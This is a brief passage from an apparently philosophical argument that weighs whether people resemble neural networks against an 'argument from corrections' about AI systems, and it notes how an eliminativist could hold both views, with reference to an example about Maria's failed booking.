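Their argument works only if people resemble neural networks, whereas the argument from corrections works only if AI systems are very unlike people. An eliminativist could consistently hold both by saying that brains and language models store information in similar ways but behave differently. But the evidence about people would then come from how brains and models store information, not from Maria's failed booking.
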